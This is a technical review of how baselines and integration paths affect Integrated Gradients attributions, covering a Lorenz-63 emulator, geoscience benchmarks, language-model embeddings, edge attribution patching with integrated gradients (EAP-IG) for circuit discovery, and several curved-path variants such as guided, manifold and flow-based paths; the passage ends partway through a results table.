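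The average forecast of z is 11.4 higher than the mean state's forecast. Moving every state in a long simulation forward by 0.25 time units gives practically the same collection of states, so the average of z is still about 23.5.

The difference comes from the product xy in the third equation. Because z stays bounded, its average rate of change over a long time is zero. As *Thermodynamic efficiency of atmospheric motion governed by Lorenz system* (2023) derives, the average of xy must then equal β times the average of z, which is about 62.7 here. At the mean state, xy is zero because the positive and negative values of x and y cancel when each is averaged separately. On the lobes, x and y usually have the same sign, so their product is usually positive.

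Physically, the baseline describes a fluid at rest whose temperature profile has the average distortion found in a moving fluid. Circulation normally maintains this distortion, so it fades when the fluid is at rest.

The system never passes through this state once it has settled onto the attractor. Followed backwards in time from z = 23.5, the solution reaches a z of about 46 after a quarter of a time unit and about 340 after a full time unit, which is far beyond the attractor.

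By completeness, the attributions for a forecast of z add up to the difference between that forecast and the baseline forecast. For a network that followed the equations exactly, the attributions would total 11.4 even for a state whose forecast is the average, 23.5. The forecasts of x and y don't have this problem, because the mean state's forecast for both is zero, which is also their average.

Higgs and colleagues write that a mean reference makes attributions explain departures from the mean prediction. This isn't true for the forecast of z in the Lorenz equations.

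Explaining the rate of change of z, xy − βz, instead of the forecast shows which inputs receive the extra attribution. With the mean baseline, Integrated Gradients gives xy/2 to x, xy/2 to y and −β(z − 23.5) to z. Averaged over the attractor, these are about 31.3, 31.3 and 0. So x and y appear to push z upwards all the time, even though z has no long-term trend, because their attributions reflect the difference between a moving fluid and one at rest.

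The same effect may partly explain why y seemed so important for the forecast of z in the study. Averaging attributions over many real baseline states would remove the surplus of 11.4, because the average output over those baselines would be about 23.5.

The emulator's own forecast for the mean state may not be 12.1. Its training data came from the attractor, so its high R² is weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. The close match with the path-integrated reference suggests that it behaves reasonably along the integration paths, but a correlation over many values can be high despite an error at one point. Running the network once on the mean state would show what it actually forecasts there.

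### Agreement along the same straight line

The path-integrated reference follows the same straight line as Integrated Gradients, so if the line passes through physically meaningless states, the reference includes the derivatives at those states too. Close agreement between the two shows that the network's gradients resemble those of the equations along the line, but it can't show that the line was a sensible choice.

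The steady states at the centres of the two lobes are (−8.49, −8.49, 27) and (8.49, 8.49, 27), and a system placed exactly at either one stays there. The equations' forecast of z is therefore 27 at both ends of the straight line between them, but only about 13.9 at its midpoint, (0, 0, 27).

For the forecast of z, the attributions are all zero because, by symmetry, the effects on the two halves of the line cancel. For the forecast of x, the attributions add up to about 17, and the split between x and y depends partly on derivatives near (0, 0, 27). The reference uses derivatives at the same points, so a perfect emulator would match it exactly.

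Lorenz-63 is also an easy case because its equations work from any starting state. A fluid could start at (0, 0, 27) and would then move towards rest. A reference for air at 142% relative humidity, however, would need equations that remain valid in a state the atmosphere doesn't reach.

### A benchmark with a known answer

Another way to test attributions is to design a function whose correct attributions are known in advance. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) did this before the Lorenz-63 study, in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. They generated a million artificial maps of departures from normal sea surface temperature at 458 ocean points, with the same correlations between points as in real observations.

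Each point i has its own function Cᵢ, made of straight pieces with different slopes, and the output is the sum

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

The function is non-linear, but each point's contribution, Cᵢ, depends only on the temperature at that point. Cᵢ is zero when that temperature is normal, so with a baseline of zero, the correct attribution of point i is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

The researchers trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 maps and tested it on the remaining maps. It reached an R² slightly above 0.99, while a linear model reached 0.65. They then measured the correlation between each attribution map and the correct one.

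| Model and method | Average correlation with the correct attributions |
|---|---|
| Network, Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 |
| Network, Input×Gradient | about 0.8 |
| Network, plain gradient | about 0 |
| Linear model, Input×Gradient | about 0.55 |

The plain gradient scored near zero because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. If the output falls by 2 for each 1 °C of warming at some point, the gradient there is −2 whether the point is warm or cold, but the point's contribution is negative when it is warm and positive when it is cold.

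Integrated Gradients scored 0.8 rather than 1 because the network had learned a somewhat different function from the designed one, despite an R² above 0.99. On the designed function, the method would be exact apart from numerical error in the integral. The derivative with respect to xᵢ depends only on xᵢ, so integrating it along any path from zero gives Cᵢ(xᵢ).

Input×Gradient has an additional error because it uses only the gradient at the input. The two methods still scored about the same, which suggests that the network's error mattered more than this one.

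The benchmark can't show whether the straight line is a good choice, because every path gives the correct answer for the designed function. The intermediate inputs are also fairly realistic. The midpoint between normal temperatures and a strong El Niño is a weaker El Niño with the same spatial pattern.

### What correlated features change

Neighbouring points in the ocean usually have similar temperatures, so a network can often use one in place of another. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) built on the 2022 benchmark to measure the effect in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. They created nine versions of the data, each with stronger correlations than the one before, and designed a separate function for each.

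They also varied the number of artificial maps from 1,000 to 1,000,000. For every combination they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting values, for a total of 360 networks. They explained these networks with the plain gradient, Input×Gradient and SHAP, a sampling method that approximates Shapley values. They left out Integrated Gradients because it had performed almost identically to Input×Gradient in 2022, so their results apply to it only indirectly.

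The researchers had expected stronger correlations to lower the average agreement with the correct attributions. With 1,000 maps, the average instead rose at first, perhaps because more uniform maps made the task easier to learn. But the spread widened considerably, with a sharp increase at the sixth of the nine correlation levels. Some attribution maps were close to the correct one and others were far from it.

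With a million maps, agreement was consistently strong even when the correlations were high. More data helped the networks find the designed function among the alternatives. Real climate records rarely contain that many independent examples.

### Errors of the network and errors of the method

If two neighbouring points always have the same temperature, a network can use either one and predict equally well, as with the two sensors that have identical readings. Suppose the true function is F = x₁, and three networks learn x₁, x₂ and the average of the two. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients attributions to (x₁, x₂) are (1, 0) for the first network, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for the third.

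| Learned function | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Each row correctly describes its network, though the second and third rows describe the true function incorrectly. The method would be wrong only if its attributions misrepresented the network.

Krell and colleagues conclude that their results varied mostly because the networks had learned different functions. They replaced parts of the maps with other values and checked whether the network's output changed as the attributions implied. If stronger correlations had made the methods less accurate, the scores on these checks should have fallen, but they generally did not. This evidence is indirect, because maps with replaced values may be unlike the training data.

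In the table above, the sum is 1 for all three networks, which suggests attributing to groups of cells. Krell and colleagues combined neighbouring grid cells into square blocks and gave each block a single attribution. Using two-by-two blocks instead of single cells substantially improved the agreement with the correct attributions, and the improvement tended to be larger for more strongly correlated data. Much of the disagreement had been about which of several neighbouring cells should receive the credit.

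They calculated the block attributions both by applying SHAP to whole blocks and by adding up the SHAP values of single cells. The results were nearly identical, which they took as further evidence that correlations had not made SHAP inaccurate. But the two calculations must agree for any function that is a sum of separate contributions, and these networks had learned to approximate such functions. The result may not hold for networks in which features interact. In an earlier study of FogNet, a network that predicts coastal fog, Krell and other researchers found that the size of the groups could reverse the explanation.

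Grouping takes no extra computation for Integrated Gradients. All the cells in a block move together along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the block's attribution is the sum of its cells' attributions. The sum doesn't show which cell the network uses, which matters little to someone studying the ocean but a great deal to an engineer who wants to know what happens if one sensor fails.

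Grouping also does not change the intermediate inputs. If the straight line passes through impossible states, the block attributions include the gradients at those states, just as the cell attributions do.

### The missing measurement

Both kinds of test mainly detect errors in the network. The Lorenz-63 study applies the same formula and path to the network and the reference, so any difference between their attributions comes from what the network learned. In the benchmark with separate contributions, the correct answer is the same for every path. Neither test measures how much impossible intermediate inputs distort an attribution when features interact.

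Higgs and colleagues regard it as established that Integrated Gradients evaluates correlated geoscientific inputs outside the data manifold, but acknowledge that nobody has measured how much this distorts attributions in realistic Earth system models. They cite Krell and colleagues as early evidence that the effect is significant. The 2025 results do not establish this, because Krell and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients and found that most of the spread came from the networks.

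Higgs and colleagues nevertheless advise against applying unmodified Integrated Gradients to large sets of strongly correlated inputs. They recommend grouping correlated features and taking baselines from realistic states, such as an observed day with similar large-scale weather. The benchmark results support grouping when the goal is to learn about the physical system. The mean-state calculation supports realistic baselines, since even in a three-variable system the forecast from the mean state was far from the average forecast.

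## What serves as a baseline in a language model?

Integrated Gradients needs inputs that can change gradually, and words can't. But a language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still common in experiments, an embedding has 768 numbers. Integrated Gradients treats each number as a feature and moves all the embeddings in a straight line from baseline to input. It then adds up the attributions of each token's numbers to give the token one score.

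Only about 50,000 points in this 768-dimensional space are embeddings of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. A straight line from the embedding of "good" to a baseline will almost never pass through another token's embedding. Like the half-atoms in the chemistry network, the intermediate inputs are points the model was not trained on.

### The all-zero embedding

Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text in their question classifier. They did the same in their translation model, except that they kept the embeddings of the markers for the start and end of the sentence. They admitted that an all-zero embedding, unlike a black image, is not a valid input. But they argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings of small magnitude, so an all-zero embedding represents the limiting case of an unimportant word.

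They gave no measurements to support this, and it may not apply to current models. Their classifier had a single task, so training could shrink the embedding of any word that didn't help with it. A general language model uses the same embedding for a word in every text, and a word that hardly matters in one sentence can decide the meaning of another.

Many current models also rescale their embeddings before using them. Meta's Llama 3 models divide each number in a vector by √(ε + q), where q is the average of the squared numbers and ε is a tiny constant. Doubling the length of an embedding leaves the result almost unchanged, so a short embedding can affect the first layer as strongly as a long one. Length still matters somewhat, because the model also adds the original embedding to the outputs of its layers.

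This rescaling makes the start of the straight line important. Suppose the numbers in an embedding have a typical size of 1 and ε is 0.00001. The rescaled vector then reaches 95% of its final length within the first 1% of the line from zero to the embedding. With 50 equally spaced steps, the first gradient is computed 2% of the way along, after most of this change has happened. The change is more gradual in models with smaller embeddings.

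Anyone with access to a model's weights can check the 2017 claim by sorting the vocabulary by embedding length and seeing whether the shortest embeddings belong to unimportant words.

### Padding, mask tokens and contrasting prompts

A common alternative to an all-zero embedding is the padding token, a filler that brings sentences to the same length. Enguehard (2023) objects in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that training doesn't adjust this token's embedding, so it may lie close to some words and far from others. The same objection applies to the all-zero embedding, which could be close to a word with a specific meaning.

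Enguehard prefers the mask token as a baseline. BERT, a model that reads a whole sentence at once, was trained to guess words hidden behind this token. The mask token can replace any word, so its embedding should ideally be no closer to one word than to another. But a baseline made entirely of mask tokens is still an unusual input, because training hides only part of each sentence. Models that only predict the next token, such as GPT-2, have no mask token, so Enguehard recommends padding for them.

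A third option is a contrasting prompt. To explain why a model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", one can use the baseline "The key on the cabinet", where "is" would be correct. Both ends of the path are then real text, and the attributions explain the choice between "are" and "is". Only "keys" can receive attribution, since the other words are the same in both prompts.

The choice of contrasting prompt therefore determines the task being studied. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". If the contrasting prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which is different from simply producing the right name.

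### Changing the path between words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, keep the padding baseline but bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Starting from the word's embedding, their method selects one of the nearest words in the vocabulary as an anchor. It then adjusts the anchor so that each coordinate of its embedding lies between the values for the original word and the baseline, and repeats the search from the anchor.

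For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, the word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0) and the anchor is at (3, 2.5). The 3 is between 4 and 0, so it stays. The 2.5 is not between 2 and 0, so with ten steps the method replaces it with 1.8, a tenth of the way from 2 to 0. The next point on the path is (3, 1.8), which is near the anchor but is not the embedding of a word.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method on BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. For DistilBERT on the SST2 dataset, the average distance from an intermediate point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to about 0.23. The new path also gave better attributions than the straight line in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, as measured by how much the prediction changed without the highest-ranked words.

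It is less clear that the shorter distance caused the improvement. The correlation between distance and one of the quality scores averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, with each correlation calculated from just three methods. On IMDB, another set of reviews, selecting anchors at random from the whole vocabulary achieved most of the gain. The score, where lower is better, was −0.446 for the straight line, −0.834 with random anchors and −0.878 with the best search.

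To score a word, Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients replaces it with the mask token and follows the straight line from the mask's embedding back to the word's, keeping the other words fixed. Between the two, the embedding is still a blend that matches no token, but the rest of the sentence keeps its meaning.

The table compares the three methods on SST2, using Enguehard's results. Each score is the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the 20% of words with the highest attributions, so higher is better.

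| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Integrated Gradients | Mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | Padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Discretized | Mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | Padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Sequential | Mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

On all three models, the discretized path does better than the straight line when the baseline is padding and worse when it is the mask token. Switching ordinary Integrated Gradients from padding to the mask token helped more than switching to the discretized path did. Enguehard concludes that staying close to real words may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

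The sequential method scores highest with either baseline. Enguehard credits this to intermediate sentences that stay close in meaning to the original, but completeness provides a simpler explanation. For each word, the attributions of its numbers add up to the model's output for the full sentence minus its output with that word masked. Any path between the two sentences gives the same total, so the intermediate inputs can't affect a word's score, apart from numerical error. Masking each word in turn would give the same ranking without computing any gradients, which would explain why the method does well on a test that removes words.

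It also requires far more computation than masking. Enguehard reports that 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days with BERT. The word scores also no longer add up to the difference between the model's output for the sentence and its output for a fully masked one. For the product x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, moving one variable at a time while holding the other fixed gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12 instead of 6.

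In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) propose another non-linear path that stays close to real words. They report that it beats existing methods on almost all their measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

### Attribution between layers

Integrated Gradients can also attribute an output to activations, the numbers that a model computes in its hidden layers. The forum post that proposed the rotation axiom argues for this use as a way to find how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in a later one. These effects are non-linear, so no single weight measures them.

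Measuring each feature's effect by removing it takes a separate run for each feature. One backward pass gives the gradient of one output with respect to every feature in the earlier layer, so Integrated Gradients with ten steps needs ten passes per output, however many features there are. Removal takes less computation for a single connection, as the authors agreed in the discussion below the post.

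Their other argument is the rotation axiom, which they justify by noting that the choice of axes in a hidden layer is arbitrary. For a single input, the axiom assigns the entire attribution to the direction of the activation vector. They call this result trivial, so they combine attributions from many inputs. They use the root mean square, which prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, but the result no longer satisfies completeness.

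The argument about axes is weaker for some parts of a model. An MLP, a block that processes each token separately, applies a non-linear function to each neuron individually, so its neurons are natural axes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a behaviour of Llama 3.1 took about 100 times fewer units with these neurons than with the MLP's output.

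### Why zero is a doubtful origin for activations

An activation of zero in one layer doesn't always produce zero in the next, so using zero to represent inactivity in every layer can give inconsistent baselines. Suppose that one layer has an activation a, and the next applies the sigmoid function, which outputs ½ when a = 0 and about 0.88 when a = 2. If a = 2 and the baseline is a = 0, Integrated Gradients attributes the difference of 0.38 to a. But if the next layer also has a baseline of zero, its attributions start from 0 instead of ½ and cover the whole 0.88, which is inconsistent with the 0.38 attributed to a.

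Layers also add constants called biases. If one treats a bias as another activation, it is unclear whether its baseline should also be zero, since the bias is never zero when the model runs. Average activations are also inconsistent between layers, because giving a layer its average input does not generally produce its average output.

A contrasting prompt avoids this mismatch. If all the baseline activations come from one run of the model, each layer's baseline is exactly what the model computes from the previous layer's baseline.

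It also avoids the unnatural values that zero can introduce. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, relay a warning that setting activations to zero may push a model outside its normal range and break it, even when the affected parts are unimportant. Mueller and colleagues note the argument that contrasting prompts give each part only values it would actually produce.

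Ordinary text may have no matching second prompt to serve as a contrast. For such text, Arora and colleagues used zero as the baseline for activations, and they report that their main findings still held.

### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues use contrasting prompts to find circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts and connections that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. The parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between these parts.

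The direct way to test a connection is activation patching, which replaces the activation passing along it with the one from the altered prompt and measures the change in the output. This takes a run for every connection. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the changes from one gradient. For a connection from part u to part v, its score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(s)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u for the original and altered prompts, L is a loss that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ᵥL(s) is the gradient of L with respect to v's input for the original prompt s. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. This is essentially Input×Gradient with a baseline, so an important connection scores near zero if the loss is flat at the original prompt.

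Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, averages several gradients instead:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every part.
2. Blend the embeddings of the two prompts in m equal steps, from the altered prompt to the original.
3. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of every part.
4. Average the m gradients for each v and combine the average with z′ᵤ − zᵤ as in the formula above.
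5. Build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, add the connection with the largest score, ignoring its sign, among those that lead into a part already in the circuit.

Only the embeddings follow a straight line. The activations inside the model can follow a curve, and the formula doesn't account for this, so the scores for a layer may not add up to the change in the loss. For example, suppose a hidden unit is h = x² and the output is h², with x going from 0 to 1. The output changes by 1. The gradient with respect to h is 2h, or 2x², which averages ⅔ over equal steps in x. Multiplying this average by the change in h, which is 1, gives a score of ⅔ instead of 1.

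EAP-IG still found better circuits than EAP on several tasks. To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues replaced every activation outside it with the one from the altered prompt and measured how much of GPT-2 small's performance remained, which they call faithfulness. When the task was to complete "Tirana, the capital of" with the right country, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size. When it was to match verbs to subjects, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, but EAP-IG's did not. On the task with Mary and John, however, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on activation patching soon exceeded 0.8.

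### Results on newer tests

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares circuit-finding methods on several tasks and models. Mueller and colleagues report that EAP-IG performed best on average, though other methods scored nearly as well. One of the benchmark's two measures is higher for circuits that include the parts that help the model answer correctly. The other is the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, where 0 is best.

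EAP-IG's advantage over EAP on the distance measure depends on one result. The published scores for the 11 combinations of model and task average 0.068 for EAP-IG and 0.075 for EAP. But EAP is slightly ahead without the result for one small model, Qwen-2.5, on the task with Mary and John, where EAP-IG scored 0.02 and EAP scored 0.15. EAP also identified the connections slightly better in another model, which the researchers built to contain a known circuit, scoring 0.73 against 0.71 for EAP-IG.

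EAP-IG's advantage over EAP is much clearer for finding helpful parts. On the hidden test set in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), EAP-IG beats EAP in all 11 combinations, with an average score of 1.56 against 0.93.

The baseline also made a large difference. For GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John, EAP's distance was 0.03 with a contrasting prompt and 0.29 with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this result because the benchmark replaces activations with those from contrasting prompts. Like tests that remove pixels from an image, this benchmark favours attributions whose baseline matches its replacement values.

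Arad and colleagues' paper describes a competition on the benchmark, in which two of the three teams improved on EAP-IG by building on it. One averaged its scores with those of other methods. The other noticed that a connection's score could be positive for one example and negative for another, and discarded connections whose sign was unstable.

RelP, a method from 2025, poses a more serious challenge. It replaces the model's non-linear operations with linear approximations when it computes the gradient, and it needs only one backward pass and no blended inputs. Arora and colleagues compared it with ten-step Integrated Gradients on matching verbs to subjects in Llama 3.1. RelP was better in almost all settings, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. They also report that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB. RelP and Integrated Gradients used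 the same contrasting prompts, so the improvement came from the gradients and not from the baseline.

### Would the model ever produce the blended activations?

EAP-IG blends only the embeddings and lets the model compute everything after them. A variant, EAP-IG-activations, sets the activations to blends of their values for the two prompts, which may be values that no text would produce. On the benchmark's harder science questions, this variant's distance for Llama 3.1 was 0.37, compared with 0.22 for ordinary EAP-IG. But it did equally well or better on several other tasks, so unrealistic activations alone don't explain this gap.

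None of these studies measures how far blended activations are from real ones. For embeddings, one can measure the distance to the nearest word, but activations vary with the whole text, so there is no fixed list to compare against. A blend of two activations might occur for some third prompt. One could test this by recording activations for a large collection of texts and checking whether the blends are farther from their nearest neighbours than real activations are from theirs.

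Hanna and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the blends contribute little. Five steps were enough for EAP-IG, and three would probably have sufficed, whereas the 2017 paper recommends 20 to 300. They suggest that EAP-IG may need fewer steps because the activations for two similar prompts are much closer together than a photograph and a black image are.

They also tried a version with no blends, which averages the gradients for the original and altered prompts. EAP-IG beat it on only one of the six tasks. For pairs of similar prompts, two real inputs can therefore provide most of the benefit of Integrated Gradients and largely avoid the question of whether blended activations are realistic. Testing the circuit can still create unrealistic activations, because replacing only some of the activations combines parts of two runs in a way the model might never produce for any single prompt.

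## Can a different path keep the intermediate inputs realistic?

Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives attributions that satisfy completeness, so the path doesn't have to be straight. Researchers have used other paths to avoid noisy gradients or to avoid inputs that can't occur. A path that avoids noisy gradients can still pass through impossible inputs.

### Guided and blurred paths

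In 2021, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, proposed letting the network steer the path. They had found that gradients on the straight line can be large even where the output hardly changes along it. For one photograph, this was the case from about α = 0.3 to the end. Such gradients give noisy attributions to pixels outside the object. Their method starts at the baseline and repeats four steps:

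1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their input values, select the 10% with the smallest partial derivatives, ignoring signs.
3. Move these pixels towards their input values and leave the others alone.
4. Multiply each selected pixel's partial derivative by the distance it moved, and add the result to its attribution.

The algorithm uses no information about which inputs can occur. Halfway along the path, some pixels have their full brightness and others are still black, as in the mixtures used to compute the Shapley value. In the humid air example, if the network's gradient is smaller for vapour pressure than for temperature, the guided path raises the vapour pressure first and reaches a relative humidity of 695%, far higher than at any point on the straight line.

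To keep the guided path from straying too far from realistic inputs, Kapishnikov and colleagues added anchors, points on the straight line that the path must pass through. They tested how well the method's attributions picked out regions that people had marked in the pictures. The score is the probability that a random pixel inside the region ranks above a random pixel outside it, so guessing scores 0.5.

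| Method | ImageNet photographs | Open Images photographs | Retina pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Guiding the path helped on ordinary photographs, but on the retina pictures the guided path without anchors did worse than even a plain edge detector. Part of the gain also came from the black baseline used for these scores. When Kapishnikov and colleagues averaged over two random baselines instead, the lead of the guided path without anchors on Open Images shrank from 0.073 to 0.007.

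Their other test used closed loops that start at a photograph, pass through two random points and return. They argue that every pixel should get zero attribution over such a loop, because the attributions from a loop and its reverse cancel. On Inception, the guided path's squared error was about a quarter of the straight line's. But the test doesn't scale the error by the size of the attributions, and a path chosen for its small gradients will tend to produce small attributions.

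The guided path needs about as many gradients as the straight line, but each step depends on the one before. Software therefore can't compute the gradients for a single input in parallel, as it can for the straight line.

Blur Integrated Gradients, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan published in 2020, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and sharpens it step by step. At each step, the method multiplies a pixel's partial derivative by the change in that pixel's brightness. The user chooses the maximum blur instead of a baseline colour.

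A blurred photograph looks like one taken out of focus, so a camera could have produced most of the intermediate inputs. Blurring is less suitable for physical fields because it averages neighbouring points. It produces the same impossibly humid mixtures as the straight-line path where cold and warm saturated air lie side by side. Neither the guided path nor the blurred path guarantees realistic inputs.

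### Shortest paths through a learned manifold

A more direct approach is to learn which inputs can occur and keep the path among them. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on images. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder g rebuilds an image from the code. The images that the decoder can produce approximate the data manifold.

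The method encodes the baseline and the input, then looks for the path of codes z(t) between them that minimises

E = ½ ∫₀¹ ‖dg(z(t))/dt‖² dt

The expression inside the integral is the squared speed at which the decoded image changes. Minimising E gives a geodesic, the shortest path within the manifold, travelled at constant speed. To find this path, the software adjusts a chain of codes until E stops falling. It then decodes the chain into images and adds up the classifier's gradients along them. In one example, the area around a dog's nose appears before the rest of the picture, whereas the straight-line path brightens every pixel in proportion.

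Zaher and colleagues compared the method with straight-line and blurred paths on photographs of pets and flowers, using two measures. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions after a small change to the picture. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions imply for an altered picture and the actual change. Lower scores are better on both measures.

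| Method | Sensitivity, pets | Infidelity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 6.41 | 0.67 | 12.19 |
| Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

These are large improvements, but they may not come from the geodesic. An autoencoder removes noise from its input, which by itself makes attributions less sensitive to small changes. A straight line between the two codes would use the same autoencoder without the geodesic. Zaher and colleagues show attribution maps for that simpler path, and for one photograph the map is nearly the same as the geodesic's. However, they don't include the simpler path in these measurements.

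They also altered photographs so that the straight-line attributions would resemble those of another picture. With one network, the similarity between the attribution maps before and after the attack was 0.43 for Integrated Gradients and 0.87 for the geodesic. The attack targeted only the straight line, and they acknowledge that someone could design an attack against the geodesic.

Zaher and colleagues trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the photographs. For an existing network trained on the photographs themselves, the path would end at a reconstruction, so the attributions would explain the prediction for a slightly different input. The autoencoder also has to be trained first, which took 150 passes through the data. Because it couldn't reproduce plain black and plain white images, the researchers added such images to its training data. The method can then use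 a black baseline, but a black image is still not a possible photograph of a pet. A real photograph would be a more natural starting point for a path that is supposed to follow the data.

### Paths that follow the network's predictions

A path can also be short in terms of the network's response. Salek and Enguehard proposed Geodesic Integrated Gradients in 2025. According to Martino and Tschiatschek, it measures distances between inputs using the network's derivatives. It finds a short path by linking nearby points into a graph or by sampling. If the network's output is nearly constant over a region of impossible inputs, crossing that region adds little to the path's length, so the path may well go through it.

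FRInGe, Martino and Tschiatschek's own method, plans the route in the space of predictions. It starts from the input and heads for a prediction that gives every class the same probability. To plan the steps between, it takes the square root of each probability. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so every prediction becomes a point on a sphere, and the shortest route between two predictions p₀ and p₁ is an arc:

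s(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) × √p₀ + sin(αθ) × √p₁] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between √p₀ and √p₁. Squaring the entries of s(α) gives the planned probabilities. With two classes and a starting prediction of 99%, the halfway point is about 82%, whereas a plain average of 99% and 50% would give 74.5%.

The software then has to find inputs that produce these predictions. At each step, it calculates how the prediction responds to small changes in the input and solves a system of equations for a direction that leads to the next planned prediction. It limits how far the input may move and penalises rough, speckled changes. It then computes the attributions from the gradients along the resulting path.

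The method doesn't always reach its target prediction. In a test without the limit on the size of each input step, ResNet-50's final prediction was about as uncertain as an even split among 88 of the 1,000 classes. The method normally uses that limit, and adding it tended to leave the final prediction even farther from the target. Numerical errors can also be large. For ResNet-50, the attributions differed from the actual change in output by 42% on average, compared with about 1% for ResNet-18.

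FRInGe doesn't use any model of the data, so nothing ensures that the intermediate inputs resemble real photographs. Martino and Tschiatschek found that, without the smoothness penalties, the prediction could change greatly while the picture acquired only faint speckles. The penalties make the changes look more natural, and they improved the scores on all six networks tested. However, they rely on an assumption about photographs, and would tend to blur the sharp fronts on a weather map.

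FRInGe had the highest average among eleven methods on five of the six networks in a test that checks whether attribution sizes match changes in the network's confidence as parts of the picture appear. On Inception-v3, it scored 0.761, compared with 0.735 for the blurred path and 0.673 for the straight line. On the ordinary insertion test, the blurred path led with 0.758, against 0.709 for FRInGe. Both tests hide pixels by blurring them, which may favour the blurred path, as Martino and Tschiatschek point out.

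On the same hardware, FRInGe took between 4.7 and 22.3 times as long as Integrated Gradients with 300 steps. For ResNet-152, one explanation took over five minutes instead of 15 seconds. A simplified version considers only the chosen class against all the others, which avoids the most demanding calculation. It did better than the full version on the ordinary insertion and deletion tests for five of the six networks, so treating 1,000 classes in detail seems to add little on those tests.

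The method also requires class probabilities. A network that forecasts a single temperature doesn't output any, so a user would first have to define what counts as a neutral forecast.

### Paths from a generative flow

Zhang and colleagues choose the path with a generative flow, a network v(x, t) that gives every point x a velocity at every time t between 0 and 1. An image of random noise that follows these velocities turns into a realistic one.

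To train the flow, the software draws a noise picture z₀ and a photograph z₁, mixes them as (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁, and trains a network to predict the difference z₁ − z₀ from the mixture. To explain an input, it runs the flow backwards from the input to a noise picture, which becomes the baseline. It then runs the flow forwards, stores the images along the way, and adds up the gradients of the network being explained.

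Many flows turn noise into photographs. Zhang and colleagues prefer the one with the least action, meaning the smallest average squared speed. Each image then moves at constant speed along a straight line. In the ideal case, as they note, the method is therefore Integrated Gradients with a baseline matched to the input. Any curve in the actual path arises because the flow falls short of this ideal.

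Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curve is useful by comparing it with a straight line between the same endpoints, on a subset of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Path | Baseline | Deletion (black) | Deletion (blur) | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Usual | 0.183 | 0.387 | 0.418 |
| Curved | From the flow | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.430 |
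| Straight | From the flow | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.429 |

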